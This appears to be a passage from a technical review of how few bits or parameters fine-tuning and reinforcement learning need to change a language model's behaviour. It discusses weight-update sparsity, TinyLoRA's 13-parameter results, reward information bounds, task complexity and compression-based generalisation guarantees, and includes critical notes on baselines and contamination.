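Mukherjee and colleagues found this with seven training methods, some of which learn from preferences between answers instead of checks of correctness. The changed weights were spread over nearly all matrices. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged in three models.

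The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ lowers the share from 96% to 72% in their sparsest model and from 81% to 52% in a model trained with the reinforcement learning method PPO, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% in a DeepSeek mathematics model.

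They then tested whether training only the changed weights would be enough. They trained a model in full, noted which weights had changed, then went back to the starting point and trained again on the same data with all other weights frozen. They did this once with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and once with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also scores intermediate steps. Restricted training did slightly better both times, averaging 41.9% against 40.3% over five tests for DPO, and scoring 72.2% against 69.8% on competition mathematics for PRIME.

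The two DPO models agreed on 94.0% of their weights, and the two PRIME models on 90.5%. Most of that agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights are the ones that full training had left unchanged. If the frozen weights make up about 80% of the model, then roughly 30% of the trained weights with DPO, and nearly half with PRIME, did not match their values from full training. All weights agreed to within 10⁻⁴, but that is a loose standard, because at the learning rate used, 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight needs about 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move that far. The experiment is good evidence that training only the chosen weights is enough to produce the scores, but weaker evidence that it recovers the same model.

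It also needs a complete training run to find those weights. If a fifth of 7 billion weights change, listing their positions takes up to 5 × 10⁹ bits, not counting the new values. Earlier runs could supply some of this position information. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

### Why do so many weights stay the same?

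Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so they expect learning from them to require little change. When they used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on its own correct answers, 91% of weights stayed the same. Preference training on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Two common techniques for keeping a model close to its starting point made almost no difference (69.8% of weights unchanged with them, 68.8% without). However, many of these comparisons use published models, which can differ in learning rate and training length as well as in data.

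They also took the unchanged weights as a sign that most weights received no gradient. This was wrong for the models in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, where about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at every step. About 99% still kept the same bfloat16 value because the steps were too small to change it. The sizes of the weights and the learning rate are enough to predict that 95% to 98% of weights will stay unchanged at each step. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) calculates that, in a robotics model, a step of 10⁻⁵ can't change any bfloat16 weight above about 0.004. In the part of the model that controls the robot's actions, 88% of the weights are above that limit.

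Two tests support the rounding explanation. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that most of it disappeared when they stored the weights in 32 bits. The model got no better at its task with the extra precision, so the many tiny changes that bfloat16 rounds away were apparently not needed.

Rounding at each step can't be the full explanation, because small steps add up in the 32-bit master copy. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight of 0.01 needs about 80 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes. If the steps go up or down at random, it needs about 80² = 6,400, because their sum grows only with the square root of their number.

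Reinforcement learning seems closer to the random case. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. The training data may therefore also contribute to the sparsity. Adam largely cancels out the size of a gradient, so small gradients from familiar answers can't by themselves keep weights still. However, familiar answers might have this effect if they produce gradients that point in unrelated directions from one step to the next.

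Zhu and colleagues propose that the structure of the base model is another cause. In their account, each step of reinforcement learning can change the model's behaviour only slightly, the pretrained weights steer that step away from the model's most important directions, and bfloat16 then hides the smallest changes. Five runs from the same base model, with different data and training methods, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. The changes also formed stripes along rows and columns.

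When Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered the matrices in one layer without changing the model's output, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in that layer only. They take this as causal evidence for their account. But a rotation also changes which individual weights are small, and small weights are the ones whose updates survive bfloat16 rounding. They also found more updates than expected among small weights, and especially few among weights that were both important and not small. Rounding would produce the same pattern, so these experiments don't cleanly separate the two explanations.

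The choice of optimiser also matters. *Do We Need Adam?* replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. For Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics, the share of changed weights fell from 8.7% to about 0.01%, and the effective rank of the updates fell by more than two thirds. The average score over six tests was 70.0%, compared with 69.5% with Adam. Qwen3-1.7B lost 1.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.0.

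So even the sparse updates that Adam produces contain far more changes than the task requires. If 0.02% of 8 billion weights change and the rest keep exactly the same stored values, the positions and new values of the changed weights fit into about 6 megabytes. That is less than a twentieth of what DARE needs at 99% deletion for a slightly smaller model, and it is enough to reconstruct the fine-tuned weights without error.

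## Why does reinforcement learning need smaller updates?

Thinking Machines Lab had expected rank-1 adapters to match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning because of an argument about how much information rewards can supply.

### How many bits a reward carries

The argument concerns policy-gradient training, the usual form of RLVR. The model writes several answers to each problem, and each earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward in its group. If one of four answers is right, its advantage is 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. For an answer τ, training then moves the weights along

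G = S × Adv, where S = ∇ log p(τ)

S is the direction in weight space that makes τ more probable. The advantage sets how far to move along it, and whether to move forwards or backwards.

Suppose the reward function R is unknown at the start, like an answer key that the model has not seen. The model writes τ without consulting R, so S contains no information about R beyond what earlier episodes supplied. Only the advantage depends on R. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, rules out gaining information about a source by calculating with a message from it. Therefore, given the training so far,

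I(G; R) ≤ I(S, Adv; R) = I(Adv; R | S) ≤ H(Adv)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity gives about another, and H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to report a quantity. One episode can't supply more information about the reward function than the entropy of the episode's advantage, no matter how many weights the model has.

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit of information, when the model is right half the time. It carries 0.47 bits at a success rate of 90%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and none at 0%, where the model learns nothing. Subtracting the group's average reward adds no information, so 32 answers to a problem still supply at most 32 bits.

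Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 problems from MATH with 32 answers to each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits, or one per answer. In supervised training, a worked answer of a thousand tokens supplies roughly a thousand bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million trained numbers, so it could hold all the reward information at about a tenth of a bit per number. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise random tokens and measured 2 to 3.4 bits stored per trained number.

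The experiments agreed with the calculation. On both MATH and GSM8K, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of reinforcement learning. The experiments used Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves mathematical performance, which makes it harder to measure what reinforcement learning adds.

It then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger set of generally harder problems. With the best learning rate for each, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically and did about equally well on unseen AIME problems. With both methods, the model began to write longer answers, check its work and backtrack.

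The same calculation gives at most 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million graded answers. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the model's results.

Capacity can't explain everything, though. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the MLP matrices in reinforcement learning too, even though both had more than enough capacity by this count.

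### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers information about the reward function, but training also changes a model in ways unrelated to that function. Suppose a broken checker set the reward for each answer by tossing a coin. The rewards would contain no information about mathematics, but most answers would have a nonzero advantage, so training would make some of the model's phrases more common and others rarer by chance.

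A small number of reward bits also doesn't imply a small or low-rank delta. S has one entry for every trainable weight, so full fine-tuning can use those 320,000 bits to change billions of weights. The resulting delta still has a fairly short description, because the rewards and the other inputs are enough to replay the run.

Thinking Machines Lab also limits the claim to policy gradients. A method that trains a model to predict what it observes could take more information from each episode.

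Tan and colleagues tested the argument by measuring what each kind of training stored. They trained rank-4 adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 2,000 problems, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The first task was three-digit addition. The model already answered 77% of these problems correctly before training, and both methods raised its accuracy to about 94%.

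Tan and colleagues estimated how much the adapters had stored about particular sums by measuring how many more bits the adapters saved on the training answers than on unseen ones. They then subtracted the same measurement for adapters trained on other sums. Supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits and GRPO about 57. Both figures are rough, since they come from three runs each and the supervised controls alone varied by 36 bits. The rewards for the 48,000 answers that GRPO graded could have supplied 48,000 bits, far more than it stored about the training examples.

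In the second task, Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the training data, such as a random two-digit code for a fictitious user. The supervised adapters stored 92% of the bits in two-digit codes and 60% of the bits in eight-digit codes, while training with GRPO stored none. Under GRPO, the model never produced a correct eight-digit code by chance. Even for two-digit codes that appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of its 1,536 guesses at each code were right.

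The bound applies to the average episode, and single episodes can exceed it. A correct guess at a two-digit code reveals all 6.6 bits of it, but only one uniform guess in a hundred is correct, so the average guess reveals 0.08 bits. On the additions, the model often produced the right answer unaided, so training could reinforce it many times. Policy gradients can therefore store specific answers, provided the model already produces them fairly often.

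### From LoRA-XS to TinyLoRA

If rewards supply so few bits, even a rank-1 adapter may be far larger than necessary. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, set out to shrink it. They started from LoRA-XS, an earlier method that takes the r leading components of a weight matrix's own singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ, and freezes them. It trains only a small r × r matrix R between them:

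W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

LoRA-XS trains r² numbers per matrix, whatever the matrix's size. At r = 1, the single number strengthens or weakens the matrix's leading direction. But Llama-3 70B has 80 layers with seven adaptable matrices each, so LoRA-XS needs at least 560 numbers to adapt them all.

TinyLoRA, the method that Morris and colleagues propose, builds R from u fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u and trains only their coefficients:

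W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Here is a case with r = 2 and a single trained number, v = 0.1, using the 2 × 2 matrix from the introduction to rank:

```
W  =  [ 3  1 ]      P  =  [ 0.5  −1 ]      UΣPVᵀ  =  [  2  4 ]
      [ 1  3 ]            [ 2     1 ]                [ −4  2 ]

W′ =  W + 0.1 × UΣPVᵀ  =  [ 3.2  1.4 ]
                          [ 0.6  3.2 ]
```

One number has changed all four weights. Several matrices can also share coefficients while each keeps its own U, Σ, V and random P. If all the matrices share one coefficient, training that single number changes the whole model.

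TinyLoRA confines training to a small subspace, as do the random projections used to measure intrinsic dimension, but it chooses that subspace using the strongest directions of the base weights. Anyone with the base model can recompute these directions, so they add nothing to the description length beyond the code. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same formula to make updates short enough for a mathematical guarantee about performance on new problems.

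In tests on models with 3 billion weights, keeping two directions (r = 2) worked best, and keeping more lowered the scores. For a fixed number of trained parameters, sharing each set of coefficients among fewer matrices worked better than giving each group of matrices more coefficients.

### Thirteen numbers on GSM8K

The best-known result comes from training just 13 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had already been trained to follow instructions. The model has 196 adaptable matrices across its 28 layers, so about 15 matrices share each number. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, not counting the code and the seed for the random matrices.

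Morris and colleagues trained this 13-parameter adapter with GRPO for three passes over the 7,500 GSM8K training problems, sampling four answers per problem on each pass. It scored 91%, and an adapter with 120 parameters scored 95%. Adapters trained by supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions scored 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and worked best with at least a million.

The run graded 90,000 answers, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times what the adapter can hold. The limit on reward information therefore doesn't explain why 13 numbers were enough. Morris and colleagues also argue that supervised training has to fit every detail of a worked solution, including the many that don't matter, such as its wording. In reinforcement learning, details unrelated to the reward appear in both right and wrong answers, so their effects tend to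 cancel over many samples, while the effects of useful features add up.

Their comparison doesn't isolate this mechanism, because the two methods also learned from different text. GRPO used the model's own answers, while supervised fine-tuning used solutions from the dataset. Prasad and colleagues found that changing the form of the training solutions changed the required adapter size by a factor of thousands. A fairer comparison would use supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of fine-tuning might behave differently.

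It is also unclear how much the 13 numbers improved the model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* gives two different scores for the untrained 7-billion-weight model, 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table. Measured from 76%, the model gained 15 points with GRPO and 7 points with supervised fine-tuning. Measured from 88.2%, it gained about 3 points with GRPO and lost about 5 with supervised fine-tuning.

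The table lists 76.0% for the untrained 3-billion-weight model, so the figure in the text may come from the wrong row. Different test conditions could also explain the discrepancy. In another experiment, Morris and colleagues describe the smaller model's score of 70% as an improvement of more than 10 points, which would put its untrained score below 60%, not at 76%.

### Harder mathematics

Morris and colleagues also trained on 8,523 of the hardest problems in a set based on MATH, with eight answers per problem. They tested on GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), the competitions AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and two other collections. These are some of the scores, in percent:

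| Qwen2.5 model | Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B Instruct | none | 76.0 | 55.0 | 32.7 |
| 3B Instruct | 16 | 80.9 | 64.0 | 37.1 |
| 3B Instruct | 252 | 85.4 | 66.4 | 45.0 |
| 3B Instruct | all weights | 87.0 | 69.0 | 48.0 |
| 7B Instruct | none | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 |
| 7B Instruct | 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 |
| 7B Instruct | 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 |
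| 7B Instruct | all weights | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 |
| 7B Math | none | 65.5 | 63.6 | 37.2 |
| 7B Math | 196 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 43.7 |
| 7B Math | 392 | 86.0 | 74.8 | 52.8 |
| 7B Math | all weights | 90.2 | 80.2 | 59.5 |

On the 7B Instruct model, training 13 numbers appears to recover 66% of the average gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 appears to recover 87%. But Morris and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models from SimpleRL-Zoo, an earlier study by Zeng and colleagues, and those scores may be for a different version of the model.

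In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) retrained TinyLoRA adapters on ten models. They describe SimpleRL-Zoo as a study of models without instruction training. When they tested the purely pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 88.0% on GSM8K and 64.0% on MATH-500, almost exactly the figures in the untrained 7B Instruct row. Early in training, the Instruct version solved 66% of their MATH training problems and the pretrained version solved 42%.

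If the 13-number adapter started from the Instruct version and the baseline came from the pretrained one, part of the apparent gain predates the adapter's training. The Instruct version had little room to improve in Kulkarni and colleagues' own runs, where even an ordinary LoRA adapter raised its MATH-500 score by only 2.9 points.

The rows for the Math version, which had extra pretraining on mathematical text, don't have this mismatch between labels. In those rows, 392 numbers recovered 70% of the average gain, and 196 numbers recovered only 29%. At 16 bits each, 392 numbers take about 800 bytes, which is still very little but 30 times as much as 26 bytes.

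Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters, in absolute terms, to reach 95% of their best score. They expect that a handful of parameters may be enough to train trillion-weight models for many tasks. Part of the trend could come from the 95% threshold, as with the 90% rule for intrinsic dimension. If the 7B model's GSM8K score of 88.2% before fine-tuning is right, it is already 96% of the fully fine-tuned score, so the model passes the threshold without any training.

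### Llama and the contamination objection

Llama-3 models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same score. With fewer than five, Llama barely improved on GSM8K, and with 500 it reached 85%. Among models with 3 billion weights, Llama scored 60% and Qwen 74% with 100 trained parameters.

Qwen may have an advantage because its pretraining data included test problems or close copies of them. Morris and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that such data contamination had made some reinforcement learning results unreliable. If Qwen had seen GSM8K or MATH problems with their solutions, a small update might only need to make it reproduce those solutions more reliably. Results on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 don't rule this out, because both competitions took place before the Qwen2.5 models came out. The rank-1 results on Llama show that reinforcement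 learning can work with small adapters on another model family, but those adapters had 3 million parameters, far more than the 13 used with Qwen.

Kulkarni and colleagues found the same divide between model families. They used GRPO, shared one set of coefficients across all matrices, and limited answers to 1,024 tokens. With four or fewer trained numbers, the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B improved by at most 1.9 points on GSM8K and MATH-500. With four, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 points on MATH-500, and its Math version gained 8.5.

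The comparison is less fair to the other model families than it appears, because they solved only 1% to 3% of the training problems at the start. In 90% to 97% of their groups, all four answers received the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model learned nothing from the group. At a success rate of 3%, a reward carries at most 0.19 bits of information. These models might respond better to small updates if they trained on easier problems.

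### A search without gradients

With so few numbers to set, training doesn't need gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation, which tests one setting of the numbers at a time. With each setting, the language model answers 256 problems once, and the program records only how many answers are right. The program then fits a statistical model to all the counts so far and uses it to choose the next setting.

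With up to four trained numbers, this search generally matched or outperformed GRPO. On MATH-500, it improved the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B by 5.8, 7.1 and 10.3 points with one, two and four numbers, compared with 4.8, 2.2 and 6.9 points for GRPO. The results depended heavily on the random matrices and on luck, and some searches missed gains of several points that others found.

A count of correct answers from 0 to 256 carries at most about 8 bits. A typical search tested about 480 settings after its initial ones, so their counts supplied fewer than 4,000 bits. Scoring whole answers for correctness can therefore find a useful tiny update even without a policy gradient. This fits the view that supervised fine-tuning needs larger updates because it has to match every token of its examples. When the update had 64 or more numbers, the search became less reliable and GRPO usually did better.

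### What the tiny updates change

Much of the improvement may come from making the model less random. Kulkarni and colleagues scored each model in two ways. In sampling, the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. In greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token. These are the results for the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, in percent:

| Trained numbers | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
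|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64.9 | 88.0 | 43.5 | 64.0 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 86.7 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| 16 | 77.6 | 88.5 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

Training 16 numbers raised the sampled scores by 13 to 14 points, but the greedy GSM8K score barely changed and the greedy MATH-500 score rose by less than 4 points. Even with 256 trained numbers, the sampled MATH-500 score was 60.4%, below the untrained model's greedy score. Random sampling can pick a bad token at any step of a long solution, so a model makes fewer mistakes when it becomes more confident in its preferred tokens. Lowering the sampling temperature, a single number that controls how random the choice is, has much the same effect without any training. If Morris and colleagues also scored sampled answers, some of their gains may come from this increased confidence.

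Greater confidence can't explain all of the improvement. An ordinary LoRA adapter with 81 million parameters raised the sampled MATH-500 score to 72%, well above the model's greedy score before this training, and even the small adapters improved greedy accuracy a little.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge needed for GSM8K and that training only has to change its style, particularly by making answers longer. In their MATH runs, adapters with more trained parameters tended to earn higher rewards and write longer answers. This is consistent with the suggestion but doesn't test it, because longer answers could be a result of better reasoning as well as a cause. Kulkarni and colleagues used a limit of 1,024 tokens, while Morris and colleagues allowed 3,072 on MATH. The lower limit left less room to improve through longer answers, which may be one reason Kulkarni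 and colleagues saw smaller gains.

Both groups trained and tested only on mathematics. Morris and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to science or creative writing.

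## How few bits can change what a model does?

TinyLoRA's 26 bytes set the coefficients of an adapter. A prompt, which changes no weights, can also improve a model's answers, and so can a few training examples together with the code to train on them. To compare these interventions, Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat each one as a computer program and measure its length in bits. They define task complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task.

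A task here consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a function S(x, y) that scores output y for input x. In school mathematics, x is a word problem, and S is 1 if y is the right answer and 0 if it isn't. The score of a program P is the average of S over inputs drawn from the distribution. For a model with weights θ and a target score δ, the task complexity is

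C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : P scores at least δ when it can read θ }

Leaving out θ gives C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model. The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. A program has to do well on the whole distribution, so it can't succeed by listing the answers to a fixed set of test questions.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

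Vergara-Browne and colleagues wanted to make a disputed claim precise. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a strong follower of instructions. They proposed that models learn their knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches them which formats to use with users. This is the superficial alignment hypothesis. ("Alignment" here just means turning a base model into an assistant.)

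Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Performance followed a power law, so it kept improving with more data instead of levelling off after a few examples. With suitable training, the models also became much better at using new knowledge to answer multi-step questions. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

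*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a base model gains when training changes only its output layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. Training this layer alone was enough to make answers safe and non-toxic, but the result fell short of the fully aligned model on school mathematics and TruthfulQA.

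Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis as the claim that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Steady improvement with more data no longer counts against the hypothesis, because a higher target score may need a longer program.

This answers the critics partly by weakening the hypothesis. The new version sets no threshold for program length or score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose one. It also allows a short program to teach the model something new. For example, adding a random eight-digit code takes only 27 bits, even though no base model contains it. Nobody has shown how long the programs must be without a model. Copying Olmo3-32B into the program gives an upper limit of about 5 × 10¹¹ bits, but supporting the hypothesis requires a lower limit.

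### Data, adapters and prompts

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short programs in several ways and recorded the best score at each length. They used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and versions of Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, all taken from the end of the main stage of pretraining.

Some programs contain training data, either 8 to 32,768 examples or the full dataset. They decode the data and train on it batch by batch, like the receiver in the earlier example of sending a dataset. Other programs contain the trained numbers of a LoRA adapter, stored at 16 bits each, or those of a variant that learns how many bits to use for each matrix. A third kind leaves the weights unchanged and puts a prompt before every question, with a few solved examples and sometimes an explanation of the task.

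Both the data and the prompts can be stored in far fewer bits than their plain text takes, because the model's predictions can be used to compress them. If a prompt has 300 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of about 22%, each token takes about 2.2 bits and the whole prompt takes roughly 650 bits, compared with about 10,000 as plain text.

The program's length doesn't include the Python libraries it can use, one of which compresses text with a language model. It also doesn't include the search that produced the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out libraries makes cheating possible, since someone could move a whole program into a library, but say they didn't do this.

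### What a few thousand bits achieve

Without adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference.

Most of these bits are probably code. The script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits, and most of the shortest programs were prompt programs. If the mathematics and translation programs were too, their prompts took only 654 and 288 bits, respectively. Even the script that runs the model with an empty prompt takes 2,952 bits.

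Olmo3-32B needed 275 times as many bits to gain another 6 points on GSM8K, reaching 78.4% with 1.2 million bits, about the size of one photograph. Even the longest programs did little better. Following instructions took more bits. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow simple rules such as "use only lowercase", all three models needed slightly more than 10⁷ bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores.

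Prompts generally gave the best scores among the shortest programs, training data among mid-length ones, and adapters among the longest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried combining data with trained numbers. They trained on a few batches, stored those batches, and then learned how strongly to apply the update from each one. The combination didn't beat the simpler programs, which could mean the results are close to the limit or just that this combination works badly.

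The same comparison weakens the objection based on output-layer training. Training only the output layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K gave neither a short program nor a high score. But an output layer that turns 4,096 internal numbers into scores for 100,000 tokens has 410 million weights, or 6.6 billion bits at 16 bits each, so this result doesn't rule out a much shorter program that changes something else.

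### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements with models at different stages of training. With random weights, the best program for Olmo3-7B reached only 1.1% on GSM8K. With pretrained weights, the best reached 67.6%. On IFEval, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. (The random model probably does so well there because some of the rules, such as avoiding commas, are easy to follow by accident.)

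Reaching a pretrained model's best score could still take a long program. For the best GSM8K scores, the measured program length was 5 × 10⁶ bits for Olmo3-7B and 5 × 10¹⁰ bits for SmolLM3. The second figure is about the size of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the best program apparently stored the whole fine-tuned model. A program that stored the training set and repeated the training run would take only about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so the true complexity at that score is probably over a thousand times lower than measured.

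Post-training included supervised fine-tuning and, for Olmo3, reinforcement learning. After it, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits hardly helped. SmolLM3's best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. This is partly because post-training for both models included training data for these two tests.

A post-trained model needs a shorter program because its weights already contain the results of post-training, which for SmolLM3 used 37.5 billion different tokens. The decoder already has those weights, so they don't count toward the program's length. That length therefore doesn't measure how many bits post-training added.

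### Why short updates generalise

The earlier limit on the gap between training and test error follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For a single update tested on m random problems, the chance that its score exceeds its true accuracy by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). Training picks one of up to 2^C updates of C bits, so the chance that any of them scores that far above its true accuracy is at most 2^C × e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to p and solving for t gives the limit, √((C ln 2 + ln(1/p)) / 2m).

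That argument assumes the model always gives the same answer to the same problem. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Yuxuan Zhu, Rohan Alur and Daniel Kang, extends it to models that sample their answers at random. The proof uses an equivalent way of sampling, in which the program adds a random number from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum.

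For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 have logarithms of −0.22 and −1.61. If the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.5, the sums are 0.08 and −1.11, and the first token is chosen because its sum is larger. If they are 0.3 and 2.1, the second token's sum is 0.49, and it is chosen instead. The first token has exactly an 80% chance of being chosen on each draw. The random numbers don't depend on the model, so one can treat them as part of the test question, and the model's answer is then fixed.

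For right-or-wrong rewards, the resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − p,

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on the training problems − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/p)) / 2m)

Here n is the number of answers sampled per problem. The term 2 ln C is the added length needed to mark where the description ends, since updates can have different lengths.

With 10,000 training problems, an update of 1,000 bits and p = 0.05, the numerator is 693 + 14 + 4 = 711, and √(711 / 20,000) is 0.19. If the model solves 90% of the training problems and n is large, its accuracy on new problems from the same source is at least about 71%. With 64 answers per problem, the penalty is 0.21 instead of 0.19.

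BitDelta uses one bit per weight, or 7 × 10⁹ bits for a 7-billion-weight model, which raises the penalty to about 490. The resulting guarantee, that accuracy is at least −489, is useless because accuracy can't be negative. With 10,000 problems, the guarantee is useless for any update longer than about 29,000 bits (3.6 kilobytes). Reducing the penalty for 7 × 10⁹ bits to 0.19 would require nearly 70 billion problems.

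### Squeezing a reasoning update into a kilobyte

Zhu, Alur and Kang developed a procedure called Progressive RLVR to get updates short enough for a useful guarantee, and applied it to Qwen3.5-4B. They first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher, a rank-64 LoRA adapter with ample capacity to find a good solution.

They then trained a much smaller TinyLoRA adapter, the student, by on-policy distillation. The student generates its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token, whereas a reward would provide feedback only on the finished answer. In mathematics, the student's reward was about 10% higher than that of a TinyLoRA adapter trained directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps.

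The student has 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in all. Zhu, Alur and Kang rounded each number to one of five values. For programming and general knowledge, over 80% of the numbers rounded to a single value near zero, so an efficient code needs less than 1 bit per number, compared with 2.3 bits if the five values were equally common. Storing the five values takes another 80 bits. The researchers also tried ten options for how many values to round to, so they count 4 bits for recording which one they used.

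| Domain | Problems in the dataset | Length of the update (bits) | Penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The last column is calculated from the formula, with an allowance of about 2 points for sampling error because Zhu, Alur and Kang measured accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems. It agrees with their report that the guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 points of the student's. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's. An ordinary rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same model was too large for any useful guarantee.

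Testing these models on unused problems is an easier way to certify their accuracy than the compression bound. Each training run lasted 200 steps with 64 problems per step, so it used at most 12,800 of the several hundred thousand available. A test on 4,096 of the rest would guarantee the accuracy to within about 2 points at the same confidence, however long the update was, because those problems weren't used to choose the update. The compression bound is more useful for explaining why a short update can't overfit badly, or when there are no problems to spare. Neither guarantee covers problems from a different source.

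### Finding an update and stating it

The 7,726 bits for mathematics describe only the student. The teacher had millions of trained numbers, but the bound excludes them because it depends on the final update, not on how anyone found it. Task complexity doesn't include the search either.

Gan and Isola (2026) give an extreme case in *Neural Thickets*. They made copies of a model, added random noise to all the weights of each copy using a different seed, and tested the copies on training problems. They kept the 50 best and combined their answers by vote. With 5,000 seeds, this raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1%. Specifying one seed out of 5,000 takes 12.3 bits, and specifying a set of 50 takes about 400, although finding that set required testing all 5,000 altered models.

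Voting accounts for some of the gain, since it also improves models trained by standard methods. In a related run with 3,000 seeds, Gan and Isola found that 19 points of the gain came from correcting the format of answers and 12 from solving more problems. The method is also less reliable on other models. Gröger and colleagues tried 300 random changes on each of 18 models and kept the best 20. Only 12 of the models had selected changes that still helped on new GSM8K problems, and on average only a fifth of the selected changes did.

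If one random weight change in 5,000 is good enough, a list of about 5,000 seeds will probably contain a good one, and specifying its position in the list takes about 12 bits. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of helpful random changes rises with model size, so specifying one takes fewer bits in a larger model. This fits the finding that larger models need fewer trained parameters in TinyLoRA.

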